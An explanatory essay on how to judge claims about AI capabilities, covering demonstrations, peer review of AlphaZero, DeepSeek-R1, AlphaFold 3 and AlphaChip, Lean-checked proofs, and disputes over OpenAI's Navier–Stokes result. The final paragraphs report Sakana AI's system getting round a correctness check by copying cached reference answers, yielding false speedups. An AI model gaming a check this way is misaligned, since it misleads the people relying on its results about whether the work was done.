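"Computers play chess better than any human" is a claim about what computers can do reliably, and Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov did not establish it. Claims that a car can drive itself, that a robot can do housework or that an AI system can replace an accountant are also about reliability. Whether they are true depends on how often the system fails, and the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. An AI that drafts advertising slogans can be useful even if it fails nine times in ten,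 but a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred is useless. Nobody can show in an afternoon of test drives that a car does better than that.

Some tasks fall between these, in that failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. If a system finds a real software flaw in 5% of its attempts, then 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of finding at least one, and its owner can discard the failures. Selecting among attempts is a legitimate part of the method here, provided that the owner can tell which attempt worked and that the claim includes the cost of all 50. The same 5% success rate would be unacceptable in a surgical robot, because its failures could injure patients.

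A question writer should therefore decide which kind of milestone the question is about before deciding whether a demonstration is enough. Mistakes tend to arise when people use evidence of an event to support a claim about an ability. In TechNews' *人型機器人影片爆紅背後的迷思* (2026), an article on viral videos of humanoid robots, experts warn that a clip of a robot dancing doesn't mean that it can do a job stably and repeatedly in a real setting.

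### What makes a demonstration informative

The easiest way to improve a demonstration is to announce it beforehand, including how many attempts there will be. A confident developer loses almost nothing by doing this, and it makes failures much harder to hide. Letting outsiders choose the task helps even more because the developer can't rehearse it, and testing on questions the developer has never seen goes further still. If the developer has to choose the task, it can at least publish every attempt.

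The recording should be continuous and include the exact inputs, the elapsed time and any human help. For a robot, it should state whether someone was steering. A log helps outsiders work out which system did what, especially if a neutral party keeps it. It is best if the developer gives others something they can run, as Cursor eventually did.

A demonstration with none of these features can still be the first sign of an ability. Most abilities are unreliable when they first appear, so someone who waits for reliability will usually recognize them late. In 1997 Frederic Friedel, who had helped Kasparov prepare, told Sports Illustrated that computers would be unbeatable at chess within five or ten years. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2, while examining only a small fraction of the positions per second that Deep Blue had. People who dismissed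 the 1997 match as six games on IBM's terms were right that the evidence was limited, but dismissing it would have led them to make poor forecasts about computer chess.

Something similar happened with the browser, but faster. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) recounts that embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the hype that they tried the task themselves, directing a single AI agent for three days. The agent wrote about 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages properly without the outside libraries Cursor's agents had used. Less than two weeks after Cursor's announcement, its sharpest critic had shown that AI could write a small working browser, though this doesn't confirm Cursor's claim about a week of unsupervised work, because a person guided the agent.

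In these cases the early sign turned out to be right, but people tend to forget the demonstrations that led nowhere. A forecaster who sees a striking but poorly documented clip should probably raise the odds that the ability will be common in a few years more than the odds that it is reliable today.

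## What does a peer-reviewed paper add?

People who watch a demonstration usually can't make the developer explain how it was produced, but a scientific journal's referees can at least try. In peer review, a journal or conference asks independent specialists to criticise a paper. These referees write reports, the authors answer them and revise the paper, and an editor then decides whether to publish it.

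Companies announce most AI results outside peer-reviewed papers. A blog post may contain little more than a headline result and a few examples. A system card describes tests and safeguards. A preprint, a paper that its authors post online without waiting for review, usually explains the method in more detail. The company decides what goes into each of these, whereas outside reviewers can demand changes to a peer-reviewed paper before it is published.

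### What referees can and cannot do

If Harrow, the imaginary company from earlier sections, submitted a paper on its model for reading Ottoman registers, the referees could ask how its staff had picked the pages. They could ask whether an ordinary handwriting-recognition program would do as well, and whether the training data included a published edition of the same registers. They could also request more tests, and recommend rejection if the answers were poor.

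The referees could not normally retrain the model, because it would cost too much. For one of the systems discussed below, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate practice games. If Harrow kept its model private, they could not run it either, and would have to assume that the transcriptions in the paper came from it.

Peer review therefore helps most in establishing the conditions behind a claim, because referees can insist that authors describe them and make comparisons fair. It helps somewhat in detecting copying, although referees usually have to trust what the authors say about the training data. Unless the referees had the model or the code, review is weak evidence that the named system produced the result or that anyone else could repeat it.

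### AlphaZero's two matches

On 5 December 2017, DeepMind posted a preprint about AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

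Chess experts objected to the match conditions within days. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers printed a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its routines for spending extra time on critical positions. The version of Stockfish was a year old, and it ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, with far too little memory for them. Romstad thought that more normal conditions would have produced many more draws. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing Stockfish's to a laptop and AlphaZero's to a supercomputer.

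The reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), appeared in *Science* on 7 December 2018 with a new match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to chess24, Stockfish had the same configuration as in the computer chess world championship, and ChessBase puts its main memory table at 32 gigabytes, up from one. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which partly answers the complaint about hardware.

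Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.45%. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, converts a score s into a rating difference D:

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

By this formula, AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. Slower games probably produce more draws, so Stockfish's earlier handicap may not explain the whole drop. The later results still support the claim that AlphaZero was stronger, but give much less support to the original estimate of its lead.

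The new paper also gave better evidence that the results could be repeated. DeepMind reported that separate training runs had reached similar strength, and it supplied pseudocode, an outline of the program that other engineers could work from. But it published only 210 of the 1,000 games, by ChessBase's count.

The referees may not deserve much credit for the fairer match. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) dates the match to early 2018, and the newer Stockfish was the latest version available on 13 January, less than six weeks after the preprint. DeepMind could easily have been responding to the public complaints.

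### What DeepSeek told its referees

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained to reason through problems. It published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and run it. A preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the method. DeepSeek submitted the work to *Nature* on 14 February, and eight referees reviewed it over several rounds, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). *Nature* published the paper on 17 September.

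R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The smaller figure alone would badly understate the cost of building such a model from scratch.

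The referees also asked about copying. In January the press had reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by those models, but acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages, some of them written by AI. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the referees could not check its account.

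One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure. He was still fairly confident, mainly because of evidence from outside the review. Other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method suggested that it worked well enough without copying.

R1 was unusually well suited to review because referees could run the model. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. By the time the paper appeared, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, so many others could have caught a false claim about its abilities, though they could not have learned its training cost by running it.

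The paper still left gaps. In the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (2026), a researcher who published a critique of the study asks what standards should apply when a journal presents a large model as a scientific achievement. In the critique, the researcher criticizes the paper's data sources, its reliance on static safety tests and its treatment of accountability.

### A referee who could not get the code

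AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structure of proteins and how they interact with other molecules, such as DNA. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although the code for AlphaFold 2 had been available since 2021. Scientists could submit molecules through a website, but they could not inspect the program or run it themselves.

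Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco told GEN in *AlphaFold 3 angst* that biologists were emailing each other in protest within an hour. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter to the journal. The letter complained about "the lack of code, or even executables", Retraction Watch reported in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). An executable is a program people can run without seeing how it works.

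One of the letter's authors had refereed the paper. According to the GGR Newsletter, a student publication, this referee asked for the code several times during the review and never got it. *Nature* published the paper anyway. It later argued in an editorial that private companies fund most research, and that journals should engage with this work while making sure it is valid and reproducible.

ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* argues that a journal should hold companies to the same standards as everyone else. It says Google DeepMind should have posted a preprint, or just a blog post, until it was ready to share what others needed to reproduce the work. That would have made the results public just as quickly, without giving them the authority of a *Nature* article. The ASBMB article also says that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity as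 a reason for publishing without the code. Google DeepMind had said it wanted to balance researchers' access against its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold3 to look for drugs.

Google DeepMind soon relented and promised an open version within half a year, according to HumanProgress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from a *Nature* news report. It released the code in November 2024 for non-commercial use, but made the weights available only to academics who asked for them. The public letter's signatories got most of what they wanted, after the referee's private request had failed.

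### The chip-design dispute

In June 2021, *Nature* published a paper by Google researchers on macro placement, which means deciding where a chip's large components should go. They had trained an AI system to do this by trial and error, and they reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than human ones on every key measure, including power consumption and speed. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

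Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, refereed the paper, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Claims of Super-Human AI Chip Layout Back Under the Microscope*. He also wrote *Nature*'s introduction to it. When he and his colleagues then tried to reproduce the work, their version did worse than human designers using conventional tools. They had to rebuild parts of the system because Google had not released them. They also learned that Google had used commercial software to make a starting arrangement of the chip's parts. Kahng retracted his introduction in September 2023 because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. Although he was an expert, he had not learned enough from the manuscript to judge the claim.

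In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's researchers blamed the replication. They objected that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on other chips, had used too little computing power, had stopped some training runs too early and had tested the system on outdated chip technology. They also pointed to Google's own chips. Google sent ten AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in August 2020, ten months before the *Nature* paper, and another 15 in September 2021. A second team at Google had reproduced the results before the company released code in 2022.

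The critics' main answer is a larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised). They used a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained, doubled the suggested number of training rounds, and also tested newer chip technology. They used half as many processes as Google to collect training experience, but cited Google's researchers to argue that this only makes training slower.

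On three public chip designs, AlphaChip's wiring was 9%, 15% and 44% longer than a commercial tool's. It came closer to human designers, beating them by less than 1% on one design and losing on the other two. Cheng and colleagues conclude that human designers and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that improves a layout by making many small random changes, still do better overall with much less computing.

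Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* is harsher. Markov argues that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps and most of the data needed to reproduce it, and that the six-hour figure left out the time spent training the system on 20 earlier chip blocks. But Markov is not neutral, because he co-authored a critical study at Google that the company declined to publish, saying the study's data did not support its conclusions. The publisher of Markov's article has since added a notice that it is investigating the article's content and the transparency of the disclosures.

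The dispute is unresolved. *Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023, then removed it a year later and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* still describes the layouts as superhuman. According to Cheng and colleagues, neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025. One critic told *Communications of the ACM* that Google could run the public benchmarks itself and amaze everyone if the system worked, but by 2026 Google had not published any such results.

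The evidence that outsiders can inspect favours the critics. AlphaChip may still be useful to Google, which may get better results on its own chips with its own training data. But Google's use of the layouts doesn't show that they beat the alternatives, which would require a comparison of the methods on the same chips.

### Can a reviewed paper date a milestone?

| System | First public description | Reviewed paper | Delay |
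|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5 December 2017 | 7 December 2018 | 12 months |
| AlphaChip | April 2020 | June 2021 | 14 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | 31 October 2023 | 8 May 2024 | 6 months, and the code came 6 months after that |
| AlphaProof | 25 July 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 15½ months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 8 months |

AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs, had the longest gap between announcement and peer-reviewed paper. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. *Nature* published the method 475 days later, nearly four months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores with newer models.

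The paper was still useful because it explained how the system worked. The authors also acknowledged that the system had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025). This information matters to someone deciding whether to build on the method, but it came too late for forecasting the 2025 competition.

AlphaFold 3 had the shortest wait. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs previewed the model and its results on 31 October 2023, about six months before the *Nature* paper. The code came out another six months later, so outsiders could not run the program themselves until just over a year after the preview.

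Publication dates are poor milestone dates because they depend on how quickly referees reply, how many rounds of review an editor wants and whether the company submits a paper at all. A forecasting question can still use a reviewed paper as evidence if it dates the milestone from the first public description and allows a year or two for the paper to appear. A question that required publication by the end of 2024 would have missed AlphaProof, even though its result was public in July.

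### Review or open code?

In an editorial titled "Bring us your LLMs", *Nature* praised DeepSeek for submitting R1 for peer review. Companies normally publish technical reports that no referee has reviewed, and academics complain that these lack rigour. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Scientific American* that rigorous review helps to verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other firms should follow DeepSeek. Tunstall focused more on safety, saying it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks unless companies share much of how they build them.

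Referees also have some leverage that public critics lack. A company can ignore a hostile post, but if it wants its paper in *Nature*, it generally has to give the referees some answer. And referees read papers that nobody else would bother to check, since public scrutiny goes mostly to famous results. Some of that scrutiny comes from rivals or people with a grievance.

Open code is the better test of whether something works. Thousands of people can run a program on their own problems, including ones its makers never considered, and they can start on the day of release. In the chip-design dispute, Kahng's team spent years reconstructing a method that *Nature* had already reviewed, which suggests how slow scrutiny becomes without code. Chess experts, by contrast, needed only the published match settings to spot the problem with AlphaZero's first match.

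A dispute from March 2026 looks much like the one about Stockfish. Google had promoted TurboQuant, a method it said cut a language model's working memory to a sixth and made computation eight times faster, and shares in memory-chip makers fell. Gao Jianyang, an ETH Zurich researcher who had developed an earlier method called RaBitQ, then published a list of complaints. According to 鉅亨網's *Google TurboQuant記憶體技術陷爭議*, a Taiwanese news report, Gao said Google's team had tested RaBitQ on a single processor core and TurboQuant on a powerful graphics chip, without fully disclosing the difference.

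If Gao's account is right, peer review caught only part of the problem. He says a referee for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, noticed that the two methods used similar techniques, but the authors left the comparison incomplete and moved their description of RaBitQ to an appendix. Gao knew his own method well enough to judge the speed test unfair, and he posted his objections on the conference's public review site, where other researchers could read them.

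Neither referees nor the public can do much of this for a model its developer keeps private. *Nature*'s handling of AlphaFold 3 suggests a leading journal will sometimes publish such work without insisting on the code, even when a referee asks for it. A journal could instead require the company to let referees run the model on tasks of their own choosing, under a confidentiality agreement. That would show that the system exists and can do the work, without forcing the company to release it. It would not let other scientists repeat the result, so the published paper should state what the referees were able to test.

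## Which results can outsiders check without access to the model?

Referees can check some results without a company's code or model, which they may never get. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk in which he reportedly said nothing. He calculated 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on another, and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 both times. Cole had reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors, but his audience could check them in a few minutes without trusting him or knowing how he had found them.

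A checkable result, such as Cole's factors, is one that outsiders can verify without access to whatever produced it. A company can therefore keep a model private and still publish something sceptics can test. A formal proof is the clearest example. A software flaw is another, because a short program that triggers the flaw shows it is real, whether a person or a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos found it.

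A lot of useful work is hard to check quickly. A specialist who checks one of Harrow's transcriptions has to redo most of the work of reading the page, and nobody can quickly check a ten-year business plan.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually leave out steps of a proof that a trained reader can fill in, and mistakes tend to go unnoticed in those steps. A formal proof includes every step, so a program such as Lean can check the whole proof.

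Someone first has to write the theorem in Lean's language, which is as strict as a programming language. For example, to state that the sum of two even numbers is even, they have to define an even number, perhaps as twice some whole number. The theorem is then that if a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, there is a whole number k such that a + b = 2k.

The proof sets k = m + n and cites the arithmetic rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In longer proofs, people and AI systems save effort with tactics, commands that make Lean fill in routine steps.

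Lean then passes the fully spelled-out proof to its kernel, a core program of several thousand lines. The kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, theorems it has already checked, and a short list of axioms, statements mathematicians accept without proof. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same checks whether a professor, a language model or a faulty tactic produced the steps.

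The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, is small so that people can examine it closely. The tactics and other tools around it are much larger, but a mistake in them can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one.

A proof that passes Lean's check establishes only the statement its author wrote down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people still have the crucial job of making sure that the statement in Lean is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians meant to prove.

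Checking the axioms is the easy part. An author working in Lean can add any axiom, including one that assumes the conclusion, or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry". But a single command lists everything a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom should be explained.

Definitions take more care. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing any number by 0 also gives 0. These conventions are convenient and cause no contradictions, but someone who forgets them can state a theorem that means something different from what they intended. A specialist therefore has to read the statement and every unfamiliar definition behind it, which is still far less reading than the proof itself.

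### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (roughly, its internal friction) and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid doesn't compress. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could blow up, meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time.

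In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Under the official description, a proof of any one of four statements qualifies. Proving A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force never blows up, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Proving C or D would show that blowup can happen in the first or second of those settings, respectively, and the proof may include an outside force as long as it is smooth.

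The smoothness requirement shows why someone has to read a formal statement carefully. One can easily write down a flow that reaches infinite speed at noon, then rearrange the equation to find the force that produces it. That force will normally become infinite at noon too, so the blowup is no surprise. C and D require the force to stay smooth even at noon. A Lean statement that required smoothness only before noon would be far easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

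Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had made partial progress. They built flows out of infinitely many layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. According to Quanta, the remaining problem was making it smooth.

OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set copies of an internal model to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. The model was still in training, and OpenAI called it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. The copies worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

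About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in roughly 50 hours, proving that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The agents had written about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes alone, or about 13 million each, which is as much text as a hundred novels. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

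On a call three days later, OpenAI told reporters about the result. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that the company had not yet published anything outsiders could check. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released Lean proofs of closely related results the night before.

OpenAI posted its proof the same day, so the public had to rely on the company's word only for hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the release included a paper and Lean files, which anyone can run.

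OpenAI's model had proved the theorem, but few people, if any, had read the whole argument in the 166-page paper. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he didn't think any human had completely verified it. This mostly meant that mathematicians had yet to learn why the theorem is true, whereas with an ordinary proof of that length it would be a good reason to wait before accepting the result.

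Some readers felt that an outside force made the problem easier than the famous one. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that people often phrase the question as whether a fluid can blow up spontaneously, but that the official description had always allowed a force. Buckmaster and Alpöge later settled the other version as well. On 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, as Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

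### What depends on OpenAI's account

Outsiders can't tell from the Lean files whether the claimed model, a rival's model or human mathematicians wrote the proof. Cryptographers have ways to prove that a particular model produced an output, but an ordinary Lean proof doesn't include such evidence.

It is also slightly misleading to say that one model solved Navier–Stokes, because the system included several models, a coding tool and the people running it. OpenAI replaced the internal model with a further-trained version during the run, used its coding tool Codex to combine the groups' best ideas, and used GPT-6 Astra for the formalisation.

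How much those people contributed is in dispute. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort at OpenAI, told Alpöge in a text message that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue. OpenAI itself says staff chose which problems to pursue, suggested different versions of the question to different groups and passed intermediate results between them. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the team to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

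Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*). Both men could be right about the facts, because people who know no fluid dynamics can still help a great deal by noticing which group of agents is making progress and giving it more computing power.

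The cost is also the company's own estimate. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that they said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. If the $15 million covers the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems, Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million of it.

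OpenAI disclosed more about failures than companies usually do, since it reported trying all the open Millennium problems and claimed to solve only Navier–Stokes. But it moved agents away from the other problems partway through, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved them. Outsiders also can't tell how many groups tried Navier–Stokes and failed.

The Euler proof is some evidence that the model could repeat this kind of success, because the same system produced it within the same week. But other scientists couldn't try the model on their own problems. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result as a milestone but called this lack of access a major problem for open science.

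### Where did the ideas come from?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent close to a year on related problems, starting from the methods of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 August they found a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth external force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. They had planned to spend more time making the proof readable, but published early when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop".

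Buckmaster was worried about how OpenAI got its result. He said that hearing OpenAI had a "forced" blowup was a red flag, because almost nobody else he knew of was working with smooth forces. He and his collaborator had also been putting all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. But he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

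OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it became public. It said the proofs differ significantly, and in the Euler case even the theorems differ, because the pair's fluid has an outside force acting on it and OpenAI's does not. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model had run without live web access.

OpenAI's first statement left open whether de-identified data from the pair had helped. In a statement the following day, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system. That period would include the breakthrough in August but not most of the pair's year of work, so the two statements are compatible, and the second does not fully rule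 out that the pair's data helped.

The similarity between the two approaches has an innocent explanation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, OpenAI's paper cites their work, and the agents had a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also says it gave its agents all four versions of the problem, which would have led some of them to consider outside forces anyway. All this makes it fairly likely that the model could have reached its proof without the pair's drafts, but it doesn't establish that the model did. The Next Web suggests information that could settle the matter: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI's rules allowed training on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

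The two sides also disagree about a call on 6 September. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He says he was discussing a possible rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to co-author that paper. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he had withdrawn on the spot. No independent body has examined either account.

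Even if OpenAI used none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's data, it benefited from knowing that somebody seemed to have solved Navier–Stokes. The rumour was wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem instead, but it was still enough to make OpenAI spend millions of dollars. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that this broke an academic norm whether or not OpenAI used the data, since mathematicians consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising early results and rush to finish first.

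On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Terence Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as his example of how an AI-generated solution might harm a field. He feared that it could arrive in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He thought the answer had little direct practical use, so much of the benefit would come from what people learned while finding it. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises a later part of his argument, in which a company runs the whole search internally and keeps the process private, so the solution adds almost nothing to mathematics.

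Afterwards Tao warned that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour alone could set off an effort on this scale. He also complained, according to The Free Press Journal, that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, though these often lead to later breakthroughs. A list of failures would therefore help both mathematicians and people judging how capable the model is.

### When does a machine-checked proof count as accepted?

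The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) does not mention machine-checked proofs. It requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. So even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028. If the institute decides to consider a solution further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts on the problem.

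Lean makes part of this wait unnecessary, but the institute also has to decide who deserves the credit. Under its rules, it pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that other researchers had already published, and it can recommend those researchers for a share of the award. This provision seems to fit the case of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa well.

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web took this as a sign that the company doubted whether its result met the criteria. That seems unlikely, since statements C and D explicitly allow a smooth force. The institute also doesn't accept submissions, so OpenAI had no claim to file.

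Waiting for the prize would delay a forecasting question even longer than waiting for a journal. Checking the formal statement is much quicker. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people online soon confirmed that the Lean proof worked. Others shortened it to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, while leading mathematicians were only starting to understand it.

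The Riemann hypothesis is fairly short to state, and specialists agree on what it means. Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is a harder case. On 26 October, OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that the pure form of the theory, without matter particles, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, whether the theory's lightest particle must have a positive mass (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

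Lean could confirm that OpenAI's construction has the properties in the formal statement, but people who know the subject have to judge whether those properties capture what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), says the committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker can't assess credit, because a formal proof has to cite the theorems it uses but not the people who thought of the strategy.

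### Enzymes, old papers and faster code

Fewer results in biology contain all the evidence needed to check them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anyone with the sequences can look for the same genes in the same databases and compare them with known systems. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and as of early October nobody knew.

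The origin of the idea was also disputed in this case. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. As with Navier–Stokes, outsiders can examine the result but not the search that led to it. The DNA sequence also leaves open what the discovery amounts to, unlike a Lean file, which settles whether a theorem is true.

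An output can be correct without being a discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the solutions were already in the literature.

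A Lean version of those ten solutions would have passed the proof checker, since the mathematics was sound. But the claim that GPT-5 had not copied them was false, and it took someone who knew the problems to notice. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and Weil could truthfully have announced that GPT-5 had done so.

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. It claimed, wrongly, that this code made some routine operations run 10 to 100 times faster. Sakana had published the code, so other programmers ran it on their own machines. One found that a supposedly much faster program was about three times slower than the standard version.

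Sakana's test was meant to confirm that each new program gave the right answers before recording its speed, but a flaw let the system get around this check. The test left the standard program's correct answers in the computer's memory, and some of the new programs could copy them without doing the calculation. Sakana admitted the error within days and said it would correct its paper.

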